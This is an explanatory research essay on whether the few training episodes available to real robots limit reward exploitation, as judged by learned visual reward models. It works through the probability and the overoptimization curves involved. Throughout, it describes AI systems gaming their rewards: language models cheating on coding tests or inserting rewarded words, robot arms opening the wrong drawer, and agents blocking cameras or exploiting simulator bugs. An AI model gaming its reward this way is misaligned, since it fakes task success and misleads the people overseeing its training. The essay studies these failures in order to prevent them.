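# Do small sample budgets limit reward exploitation in real-robot reinforcement learning?

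## Learned rewards, robot training and the sample-budget argument

In reinforcement learning, a robot attempts a task, each attempt receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the robot's controller to make high-scoring behavior more common. On some robots, a neural network now computes the score from camera images, and such networks make mistakes. If the network gives high scores to some kind of failure, training can make that failure more common, so scores rise while the robot still fails at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or reward exploitation.

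Physical robots practice slowly, so an experiment on a real arm usually allows tens to thousands of attempts at a task, while a simulated arm may get tens of thousands or more. The argument that this makes real robots fairly safe from reward exploitation has several steps, each of which can fail separately. According to this argument, practice ends before the robots find the behavior that fools the reward network.

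### Policies, episodes and rewards

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies learned rewards using a task in which a robot arm is told to open the middle drawer of a small chest. The arm is controlled by a *policy*, a mapping from what the robot observes to what it does next. An *episode*, or rollout, is one attempt at the task, from the reset of the scene to the end of the motion. Engineers usually train the policy to imitate demonstrations first, then train this *starting policy* further with reinforcement learning. One of the starting policies here opened the correct drawer in about 17% of its episodes.

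The *true reward* is what the designer wants, measured independently of the score used in training. Luo and colleagues counted a success when the middle drawer came out by at least 54 millimeters, a distance they could get directly from the simulator's state. In a laboratory, someone must instead fit a sensor to the drawer or watch the robot and record the result. Training therefore often uses a *proxy reward*, an imperfect substitute for the true reward.

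A *learned visual reward model* is one such proxy. It is a neural network that scores an execution from camera images and, usually, the instruction. Two that recur in the robotics literature are Robometer and RoboReward. In the drawer experiments, Robometer received eight frames of an episode and returned the probability that the task had succeeded by the last frame. RoboReward grades the whole episode from 1 to 5, and neither model measures how far the drawer moved.

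Engineers accept this because the alternatives are tedious. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) describe two alternatives. People can label every episode by hand, or they can write a reward formula and tune it by trial and error, which tends to produce a brittle formula. Each task also needs its own formula. One that checks for a bowl resting on the plate and an open gripper doesn't work for a task with drawers. A reward model that takes the instruction as an input can, in principle, judge both tasks. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) count 114 methods built on that idea in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*.

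Labeling episodes by hand becomes impractical as training runs grow. One run in the drawer study takes 5,040 episodes, and Luo and colleagues identify labeling them all as the work a learned reward is meant to remove. A learned reward is less necessary for a hundred episodes, since an operator already beside the robot can record success or failure at the end of each one. Learned rewards are therefore most useful in long or unattended training, where a policy also has the most chances to exploit them.

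### Exploitation, overoptimization and noise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Suppose the task is to open the middle drawer, but the reward model gives a reward of 1 for opening any drawer. Policy A opens the middle drawer in four out of ten episodes and otherwise touches nothing, so it averages 0.4 on both the proxy and the true reward. Policy B opens the middle drawer in three episodes and the upper drawer in the other seven, so it averages 1.0 on the proxy and 0.3 on the true reward. Training that moves from A to B makes the robot worse at the task.

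Almost every proxy is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues proved that if all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only when it or the true reward is constant. But a proxy counts as hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, whether or not a given training run would move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues left open whether hackable proxies might be safe when subject to "only limited optimization". Training on a small number of episodes might be one way to limit optimization.

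*Reward exploitation* here means raising the proxy reward through behavior that does not achieve the task. In a well-known robotic case, which Skalse and colleagues recount, a robot placed itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Some definitions are narrower. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves the term reward hacking for policies that end up with lower true reward than the policy they started from. By that standard, a robot that goes from two correct drawers in ten to three, but also from no wrong drawers to five, is not reward hacking. The broader definition suits robots better because the wrong drawers are a problem for the people using the robot, even if it also gets more drawers right.

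*Overoptimization* is the regime in which further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward. Typically, both rise together at first, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the true reward fell suddenly. Researchers often plot these curves against *KL divergence*, which measures, in nats, how far the trained policy's behavior has moved from the starting policy's. Exploitation can begin well before the true reward falls, since a policy may learn the task and a trick for raising the proxy at the same time.

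Neither is the same as plain noise. Any reward model will produce some *false positives*, failed executions that it scores as successes, but it matters whether the policy can do anything to cause them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for language models. It calls an error random if, given whether the answer was right, the error doesn't depend on the question or on what the model wrote, and systematic if it does, for instance on a particular word.

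The arithmetic of random errors is simple. Let r* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, let ρ⁺ be the share of failures that the model wrongly passes, and let ρ⁻ be the share of successes that it wrongly rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, write the average score as

E[score | r*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*.

With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, a failed drawer attempt scores 0.2 on average and a successful one 0.9. The gap is 0.7 instead of 1, so training still favors success, but the signal is weaker. Every kind of failure has the same average score, so the policy can't learn to exploit the errors.

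Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, if a reward model counts any open drawer as a success, a robot that opens the upper drawer instead of the intended one is rewarded every time, so training reinforces the mistake. Glare through the laboratory window can also raise the score systematically, but this error is not exploitable because the robot cannot produce the glare.

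Egashira and colleagues tested random and systematic errors on arithmetic problems by deliberately making the checker faulty. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. The error rate at the start of training predicted these outcomes poorly, because a model that rarely uses the trigger word at first can learn to use it in every answer.

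However, Gupta and Joshi find that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, as it is for a robot limited to a hundred episodes. A disappointing hardware run could therefore reflect noise, exploitation or both. One way to tell is to track the false-positive rate among failures during training, which stays constant under random noise but rises under exploitation.

### Four settings and what an episode costs in each

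Evidence on reward exploitation comes from four kinds of training, which differ greatly in how easily they produce episodes. The *sample budget* is the number of scored episodes a policy can collect during training.

Training on a physical robot uses tens to a few thousand episodes. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of data collection on real arms, compares published systems. ConRFT collected roughly 80 to 120 episodes during online training. RL-100 collected between 129 and 990 online episodes per task, in addition to several hundred from earlier rounds. Its orange-juicing task used 1,890 episodes in total, over 31.5 hours of robot time.

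Time, motor wear and the need for human help limit how many attempts a real robot can make. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) recorded the seconds, joint travel (a stand-in for motor wear) and calls for human help for each attempt by a small home-built arm that moves a cube into a tray and back. In their first ten-minute session, the arm completed 11 attempts. Successes took 18 to 40 seconds, while failures could last up to the 48-second limit and took up 56% of the execution time.

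That arm reset its own scene. When people do the resetting, it can take longer than the task. One 200-episode session of cable routing in *Mulligan* lasted about 5.2 hours and yielded 104 minutes of recorded motion, or roughly 94 seconds of session time and 31 seconds of movement per episode. At that pace, a single 5,040-episode run of the drawer experiment would take a robot and its operator some 130 hours. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the constant vigilance required of a human supervisor also limits how long training can run.

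In a simulator, resets need no manual work and many copies of the scene run at once, so sample budgets start in the thousands and go up by orders of magnitude. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 80,000 simulated episodes just to teach a camera-based policy to copy one they had already trained. Simulation speed depends heavily on the physics involved. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) reports about 2 million simulation steps per second on one graphics card for balancing a pole on a cart, but only about 8,900 for pushing a soft body. Even modest simulated training would take a long time on a real robot. The runs in *SafeExplorer* (2026) finished within about half a day on four processor cores but correspond to between 44 and 111 hours of robot time, while earlier work on real hardware trained for roughly 20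 minutes.

A *learned world model* falls between the two. It is a network that predicts what the robot would observe after its actions, and it replaces the robot or a hand-built simulator. In *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), engineers first run the starting policy on the real robot and fit a video-prediction model to the recordings. The policy then acts inside the predicted video, a reward model scores these imagined episodes, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), such methods are meant to replace expensive physical interaction. *VLAW* (2026), for example, collects 50 real episodes per task category and shows its world model generating 15 different imagined attempts from one recorded starting image. The number of real episodes can therefore stay in the tens while the number of scored episodes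 grows with computing power.

The fourth setting is language-model training, which involves no robot. Developers often train a language model against a preference model, a network that is fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. An episode is one sampled answer and requires only computation. Egashira and colleagues, who used a checker rather than a preference model, drew 256 answers at every training step, or 12,800 in fifty steps. Language models are relevant because researchers have measured overoptimization in them in some detail, though generating text differs from moving an arm in more ways than how easily samples can be collected.

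### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the sample-budget argument runs as follows.

1. To exploit a reward, a policy must find failures that score highly.
2. Finding them takes many episodes.
3. Physical robots collect few episodes.
4. Reward exploitation is therefore milder on hardware than in simulation.
5. The protection lasts only while episodes stay scarce.

Premise 1 assumes that a policy has to search for behavior that exploits the reward model. To check this, one can run the starting policy before any reinforcement learning, score its episodes with the reward model, and have a person or a simulator label each episode as a success or failure. If some failures already score highly, such as episodes where the arm opens the wrong drawer, the policy doesn't need to search for an exploit.

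The "many" in premise 2 and the "few" in premise 3 should both be counted in episodes. The argument works only if a policy needs more episodes to find an exploit, and to repeat it often enough for training to reinforce it, than the robot collects. The useful evidence on premise 2 is how often exploitable failures occur per episode, along with records from training runs of when an exploit first appeared and when it became the policy's usual behavior. Published robot budgets can help test premise 3 if they count every episode that influenced the policy, including those from earlier rounds and other robots.

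Still, the number of episodes captures only part of the optimization pressure on a reward model, because an algorithm that reuses each episode many times can change a policy a lot with little data. Liang and colleagues argue that the fidelity a reward model needs grows with the pressure a decision puts on it.

Testing the conclusion in step 4 requires hardware experiments that report both the proxy reward and an independently measured true reward. Finding only mild exploitation on a robot would not be enough to show that the small budget limited it, because hardware experiments also tend to differ from simulated ones in their algorithms, tasks and amount of human correction. The cleanest test would hold the task, reward model, starting policy and algorithm fixed and vary only the number of episodes.

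If step 5 is right, exploitation should grow when the same robot keeps training or when a fleet pools its experience. World models offer the clearest test, because they remove the limit on scored episodes without adding physical ones. But they also introduce their own errors. For example, a drawer may open in the model when the real one would have stayed shut.

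## How many episodes it takes to find an exploit

Premises 1 and 2 hold that a policy has to find high-scoring failures and that this takes many episodes. How many it takes depends on how often the policy stumbles on such a failure by chance. Suppose each episode has the same probability p of containing a particular exploit, whatever happened in the episodes before it. The chance of meeting the exploit at least once in N episodes is then

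1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an exploit turns up on average once in 10,000 episodes (p = 0.0001), a robot that trains for 100 episodes has about a 1% chance of encountering it. Over 5,040 episodes, the length of one training run in the drawer study by Luo and colleagues, the chance is about 40%. A policy trained for a million episodes in simulation will encounter the exploit about 100 times on average, and is almost certain to encounter it at least once.

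The chance of encountering an exploit at least once reaches 50% after about 0.69/p episodes, or roughly 6,900 when p = 0.0001. Raising the budget from 100 to 5,040 episodes lowers the p at which this chance is 50% from 0.007 to 0.00014. One encounter may also be too few for training to reinforce the behavior. With p = 0.0001, the chance of at least two encounters in 5,040 episodes is only 9%.

These figures favor premise 2, but they describe a single exploit, and a reward model can have many. If it has fifty unrelated blind spots with p = 0.0001 each, a robot has a 39% chance of hitting at least one within 100 episodes. A small p is also hard to establish. If someone reviews 100 episodes of the starting policy and sees no high-scoring failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. At that rate, the robot would have a 95% chance of producing at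 least one such failure in its next 100 episodes.

### Why the formula can overstate the cost

The formula treats p as fixed, which can make an exploit look much harder to reach than it is. To fool the reward model, for example, the gripper might have to reach the wrong handle, close on it, pull, and hold the drawer open until the last frame. If each step has a one in ten chance of succeeding after the previous one succeeds, the whole sequence has p = 0.0001. A reward given only at the end gives the policy nothing to learn from until it completes all four steps in one episode.

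A *dense reward* gives a score at every step, and if that score rises toward the exploit, the policy can learn the exploit in stages. For example, it might reach the wrong handle in one episode out of ten and score a little higher, so training makes reaching that handle common. It then closes the gripper on the handle in about one episode out of ten, and so on. If there are four stages and each takes 50 episodes to learn, the policy arrives at the exploit after 200 episodes, although its chance of getting there by then is only 2% under the formula. Learned reward models can produce such scores. The published training recipe for Robometer, which Luo and colleagues also tried on the drawer, rewards predicted progress at every step.

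Each policy update changes p even without a reward designed this way, because training on one behavior also shifts similar ones. If p_t is the probability after t updates and the robot collects n episodes between updates, the chance of an encounter becomes

1 − ∏ (1 − p_t)^n.

Luo and colleagues ran 40 updates with 126 episodes for each. If p, the chance of meeting the exploit in one episode, stays at 0.0001, the chance of meeting it during the run is 40%. If p starts there and grows by 10% at every update, the chance is more than 99%. With ten updates of ten episodes each, the same growth raises the chance only from 1.0% to 1.6%, and p would have to double at every update to bring it to about 65%. A small budget therefore helps by limiting the number of episodes and, unless the algorithm makes many updates per episode, the number of times p can grow.

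Once the policy has met an exploit, a single high score can have a large effect. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a common algorithm for training language models, and Luo and colleagues also used it in part of their study. It compares several attempts at the same task and weights each attempt by

(score − group average) / standard deviation.

If one attempt out of 64 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the successful attempt gets a weight of about 7.9, while each of the others gets −0.13. The update therefore makes whatever happened in that one attempt more likely, even if it was an exploit.

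Experiments on language models confirm that the starting value of p is, by itself, a poor guide to when exploitation begins. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs, averaging about 59,000 attempts each, in which a model solved programming problems and could also cheat, for example by supplying its own tests. It defined the onset of cheating as the first update at which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts. Some models that cheated more often before training had a later onset than models that cheated less. With the same starting model, onset depended on the learning rate and the order of the problems, and it differed between repeats of the same run. Onset came 97% later, on average, with problem orders chosen to delay cheating than with four ordinary orders.

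Deng and colleagues also found that cheating could take over at an earlier update when they increased the number of attempts at each problem, which they varied from 16 to 64. They suggest that more attempts make a rare exploit more likely to turn up. But a robot's budget is counted in episodes, and an update with 64 attempts per problem uses four times as many episodes as one with 16, so cheating that takes over at an earlier update may not have needed fewer episodes.

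### From the first encounter to a habit

Reinforcing an exploit can take far longer than finding it, which supports the argument that small sample budgets limit exploitation. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers at the AI company Prime Intellect trained a small language model to write a story about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using one particular word. They repeated the experiment with words that the untrained model used at very different rates. Each run had 100 updates with 128 answers per update, or 12,800 episodes.

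| Rewarded word | Share of answers before training | Average episodes to a first occurrence (1/p) | Episodes until half of the answers used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 1 | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 13 | 1,408 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 64 | 2,304 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 213 | 5,632 |
| copper | 0.31% | 323 | 5,760 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 625 | more than 12,800 |

"Copper" should have appeared within a few hundred answers, but it took 5,760 answers before half of them contained it. "Forgotten" appeared almost from the first batch and still took 1,408 answers to become that common. Apart from "whisper", no word in the table could have spread that far within 100 episodes, which is less than one batch.

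Prime Intellect concluded that training can amplify any exploit, however rare, but takes longer to amplify rarer ones. The experiment supports this for rates down to 0.16%, at which the model would use the word about 20 times during the run even if training changed nothing. Prime Intellect didn't test exploits with rates of 0.01% or less, which may never appear in a run of that length.

These counts also don't transfer directly to robots. Hardware methods such as ConRFT are designed to learn from about a hundred episodes of online practice. An algorithm that can make correct behavior reliable in that many episodes can do the same for an exploit that starts out equally frequent and scores equally well. How fast the robot learns the task is therefore a better guide to how fast it could learn an exploit than any count from language models.

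How quickly an exploit spreads also depends on how much reward the model can earn without it. In another set of runs, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" alongside a list of writing rules. When the model could earn the visible reward only by satisfying every rule, it almost never did, and "silver" took over after 38 updates. When seven rules each earned partial credit, the model kept improving at the task, and "silver" took over after 77. When Deng and colleagues put easy problems first, cheating took over sooner than with many other orders, possibly because correct answers were rare by the time the model reached the hard problems. By the same reasoning, a robot that rarely succeeds at its task is more likely to learn an exploit within the same sample budget than one that is making steady progress.

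Some exploits are so hard to find that models barely learn them during training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested Qwen 3 language models on about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Some loopholes required only a particular comment in the code, but others were difficult even for strong models. One required the program to change its own test inputs to cases with known answers. Across many variants of reinforcement learning, the models learned to use the loopholes very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for some. In one run, measured exploitation grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that measured exploitation came from honest but faulty programs that passed weak tests. These results are the best support for premise 2 among the language-model experiments, but they came from models that were reluctant to cheat.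 After training on examples of some loopholes, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new ones when asked to. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

### How much information the rewards carry

Information theory provides another defense of the argument. Suppose the robot receives only a pass or a fail at the end of each episode. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues consider this setting more realistic for robotics than a reward at every step. After N episodes, there are at most 2^N possible records of passes and fails, so the record can distinguish at most 2^N reward functions and carries at most N bits about the reward function. A robot with 100 episodes gets at most 100 bits, and the drawer run would get at most 5,040. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without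 Regret* applies the same calculation to a language model that wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, and gets 320,000 bits.

The true amount of information is usually lower. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a person's choice between two options can be very unpredictable and still carry almost no information about the reward they have in mind. Rare events also carry little information on average. If one episode in 10,000 passes, each pass-or-fail result carries about 0.0015 bits, and 100 results carry about 0.15 bits.

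But the bound alone doesn't prevent exploitation. Identifying one behavior among 10,000 equally likely ones takes only about 13 bits, so 100 informative results would be more than enough to find an exploit. But nearly every result is a fail, which carries little information, until the robot first performs the exploit, so the number of episodes needed still depends on p.

Learned reward models also rarely return only a pass or fail. RoboReward's five grades can carry up to 2.3 bits per episode. A score with 256 levels at each of 200 steps can carry up to 1,600 bits per episode, or 160,000 bits in 100 episodes, which is half the total for the language model's 320,000 answers. Neighboring camera frames look much alike, so the real figure would be well below this maximum, but it could still be far above one bit per episode.

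Limited human feedback doesn't change this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted a reward network to people's choices between pairs of short video clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned a backflip this way from about 900 bits of human feedback. Those bits trained the reward network. The policy then trained on the network's scores over about 70 hours of simulated experience, so it received far more reward information than people had supplied. A reward network fitted to so few human answers can also make more mistakes.

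### Three kinds of exploit

How much a small budget helps depends on both p and whether there is a slope. We can call exploits *common*, *gradual* or *isolated*.

A common exploit already appears regularly in the starting policy's episodes. In the drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that one starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of episodes before any reinforcement learning. At that rate, the policy has a 95% chance of opening the wrong drawer at least once within 20 episodes, so even a very small budget offers little protection.

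The starting policy may never perform a gradual exploit, but a series of small changes leads to it, and each one raises the score. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) gives an example from a simulated humanoid. The reward for following a speed command was exp(−v²/σ²), where v is the error in speed and σ was 0.5. When the command was to stand still, drifting at 0.2 meters per second still earned 85% of the full reward. The curve is almost flat near zero, so the penalty for a very slow drift is tiny, while any benefit of drifting, such as easier balance, grows in proportion to the speed. Moving slightly forward therefore scored higher than standing still, and the trained policy crept forward on every command to stop. Ordinary random variation in the policy's movements was enough to show that drifting scored higher, so finding the exploit took no luck. Bora added a penalty proportional to the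 speed, which cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 meters per second.

An isolated exploit is rare, and none of the intermediate steps toward it raises the score. The loophole with the altered test inputs is an example, because completing only half of it earns nothing. For such exploits, p stays close to its starting value until the first encounter, so the discovery formula applies almost unchanged and the budget argument is strongest. Each additional step an exploit requires lowers p and strengthens the protection. If each step happens by chance one time in ten, an exploit with four steps has p = 0.0001 and one with six has p = 0.000001.

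A behavior's type, among the three, depends on the reward and the starting policy as much as on the behavior itself. Opening the wrong drawer would be isolated for a policy that never goes near that drawer and earns a reward only at the end. With a progress score at every step, the same behavior could become gradual. Engineers who choose a dense reward to speed up learning may therefore lose some of the protection a small sample budget would have given them.

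### Training amounts in simulated cases

Many examples of exploitation in simulation have been published, but few include the number of episodes before the exploit appeared. In the 2017 work on human preferences, a simulated robot hand blocked the camera's view so that it only seemed to grasp its object. OpenAI didn't report how much training the hand received. The nearest figure from the same project is the 70 hours of experience used to train the backflip, which would be a long but possible run on a physical robot.

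Christiano and colleagues also found that collecting new human feedback during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Most robot reward models stay frozen during training, so they lack this protection.

The best-documented count comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored when all of them were out of sight, and the seekers scored when they could see at least one. The hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million episodes. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps about 75 million episodes later, and the hiders took another 10 million to start locking the ramps away. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it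 across the floor to the shelter. This worked because an agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it.

At the pace of the cable-routing session in *Mulligan*, 380 million episodes would take a physical robot more than 1,100 years. This somewhat overstates the search, since the seekers had little reason to surf until the hiders locked the ramps, but surfing still took about 270 million more episodes to appear. Batch size also mattered. OpenAI reported that runs with smaller batches, meaning less experience per update, never reached the stage at which hiders locked the ramps.

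*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied training time more directly, using the Atari game Riverraid. The true reward was for surviving while flying smoothly, but the proxy put too little weight on smoothness. Both rewards rose early in training, but later the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. This fits premise 2, because a run that stopped early enough would have avoided the fall in true reward.

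The size of the network also mattered. In a traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues rewarded high average speed, although the aim was short journeys. Small networks learned to merge cars onto the highway with little disruption, but larger ones learned to stop the merging car on the ramp, which kept the other traffic fast. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. A budget too small for a small policy to find an exploit may therefore be enough for a more capable one.

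In a recent case from large-scale parallel simulation, Bora trained a humanoid in 2,048 copies of the scene at once on a single laptop graphics card. The 13,500 updates took about 660 million control steps, or some 3,700 hours of robot time. For walking on rough terrain, Bora had removed a penalty on turning the waist, and the waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit in every step. The problem was not apparent from the logs, because the twisted robot earned more reward than the corrected version (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%). With no term for the waist in the reward, small incidental benefits pushed the joint in one direction until it reached its limit. The exploit therefore developed gradually, and the 3,700 hours are only an upper limit on the training it required.

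Another failure of the same robot took much less training. Bora wanted it to lift one leg and raised the difficulty whenever the tracking error, averaged over all the joints and the whole movement, fell below a threshold. The robot kept both feet on the ground. Its lifting hip missed the target by 59 degrees, but the other joints were accurate enough to keep the average far below the threshold. The difficulty went up seven times within about 300 updates, or roughly 80 hours of robot time, although the robot had not learned the skill. It didn't have to search for this solution, because it had already trained to stand on two feet. The requested pose would also have tipped it over, so it couldn't earn a better score by lifting its leg as asked.

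The largest count, 380 million episodes, is for an isolated exploit in a competitive game. The leg-lift failure, which is closer to what happens in robot training, needed no discovery. The evidence from simulation supports premise 2 for isolated exploits but gives little support for the other two kinds.

### Physics exploits and reward exploits

Box surfing also differs from the other cases because it is a *physics exploit*, which depends on a fault in the simulated world. The seekers did find the hiders, so the reward was correct, but no physical robot could travel that way. A *reward exploit* uses behavior that is physically possible but that the reward scores too highly, such as blocking the camera or opening the wrong drawer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two as separate failures. It recommends checking for reward hacking by looking for a loophole in the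 reward, and for a simulator bug by testing whether a simple scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behavior.

Agents trained to play hide-and-seek exploited both the physics and the reward. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, some seekers exploited the physics by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launching themselves into the air. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Pan and colleagues class the endless running as reward hacking, and a wheeled robot could do the same if its reward had the same gap. In their own experiments, some agents found a bug in the game Riverraid that froze the plane at the start of a level. Pan and colleagues had rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, so a frozen plane scored very well.

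Robot simulators also have faults of this kind, and some are frequent. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined a task in which an arm places a can in a basket. The physics engine sometimes registered an overlap of about two centimeters between the can and the basket wall when they weren't touching, and corrected it by throwing the can out at several meters per second. This happened in 37 of one policy's 90 episodes, and 16 of those still counted as successes, in some cases because the can landed back in the basket. In another simulator, objects stuck to an open gripper. The study tested finished policies, so it doesn't show any policy learning to use these faults, but reinforcement learning could reinforce behavior that triggers them whenever that raises the score.

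A policy that exploits errors in a simulator tends to fail on the real machine. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a legged robot for research, reports a behavior that earned a high reward in simulation but that the physical robot could not reproduce. The problem did not arise when the robot learned directly on hardware. Learned simulators can have the same problem. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), policies that almost never fell in the simulator's predictions fell in all 80 test episodes in a physics engine.

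A physical robot has no simulator faults to exploit, however many episodes it practices for. Comparisons that count exploits of simulator physics will therefore make hardware look safer for a reason unrelated to the sample budget. Only reward exploits should count for step 4 of the argument.

A policy can also learn reward exploits before it runs on a robot. Luo and colleagues found that policies that had learned to open the wrong drawer in simulation also did so on a physical arm. A small hardware budget limits only the search for exploits on the hardware. If engineers first train the policy in simulation against the same reward model, the policy can start on the robot with exploits that took thousands or millions of simulated episodes to find.

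## Overoptimization curves from language models and what they imply for robots

The number of episodes before an exploit appears poorly predicts how much damage it does afterward. Researchers have measured this damage in some detail for language models with overoptimization curves, in which the true reward rises to a peak and then declines as training moves the policy further from its starting point. A robot whose sample budget ran out before the peak would avoid the decline. Whether a hundred episodes end before the peak depends on how far they move the policy, which varies greatly between training methods.

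### A large reward model in place of people

The best-known curves come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The true reward of a language model's answer is how much people like it, but collecting enough human judgments for a smooth curve is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

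They optimized in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. The other method, reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy a little at each training step. PPO is also the method Luo and colleagues used on the drawer task.

Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy scored one about tornadoes highest, at 0.90, but the gold model gave it −0.34. Single prompts don't follow the average trend closely. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy's top choice was about potholes, and its gold score was even higher than the sponge's. Most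 people would think the sponge is the better answer, so the gold model is also imperfect, and the curves don't measure any difference between its scores and what people want.

### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. With the starting policy's average score set to zero, two formulas fit the results:

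best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the average gold score, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger α makes the score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

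The score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β).

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

The exponential makes the second peak very sensitive to the quality of the proxy. If α/β falls from 3 to 2.5, the peak moves from about 55 nats of KL divergence to about 20.

The formulas also give the gain lost by stopping before or after the peak. Let x be the distance the policy has moved as a fraction of the distance to the peak, both measured in d. The policy then achieves a share of the peak gain equal to x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. A policy that stops halfway to the peak gets 75% of the gain under the first formula and 85% under the second. A policy that goes twice as far as the peak keeps none of it under the first and 61% under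 the second. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses less of the gain than going too far by the same factor, which is encouraging for small budgets.

### How far a given number of samples moves the policy

For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is the KL divergence:

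KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to about 3.6 nats at n = 100, 7.5 at n = 5,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. The corresponding values of d are 1.9, 2.7 and 3.2, so 600 times as many samples increase d by only two thirds.

Under this formula, the sample budget has little effect on the true reward. If the true reward peaks at n = 5,000, a run with n = 100 gets about 91% of the peak gain. If it peaks at n = 100, a run with n = 5,000 keeps about 80%. Training a better proxy could change the outcome much more than cutting the budget by a factor of fifty.

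Reinforcement learning is different because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If every step uses the same number of episodes, fifty times as many episodes move the policy about fifty times as far in d. If a run of 5,000 episodes ended exactly at the peak, a run of 100 episodes with the same settings would get only about 10% of the peak gain, but it would be far from the decline. If the peak instead came at 100 episodes, the true reward would be back at its starting level by about 270 episodes.

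If the training settings stay the same, these figures suggest that the sample budget matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, as the budget argument requires. But a method designed to learn on a real robot from about a hundred episodes could change the policy as much in those episodes as another algorithm does in 5,000.

### A short run as an unplanned penalty

Developers often discourage a policy from moving too far by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes

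average proxy reward − λ · KL.

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, λ. A stronger penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, an effect they describe as "akin to early stopping".

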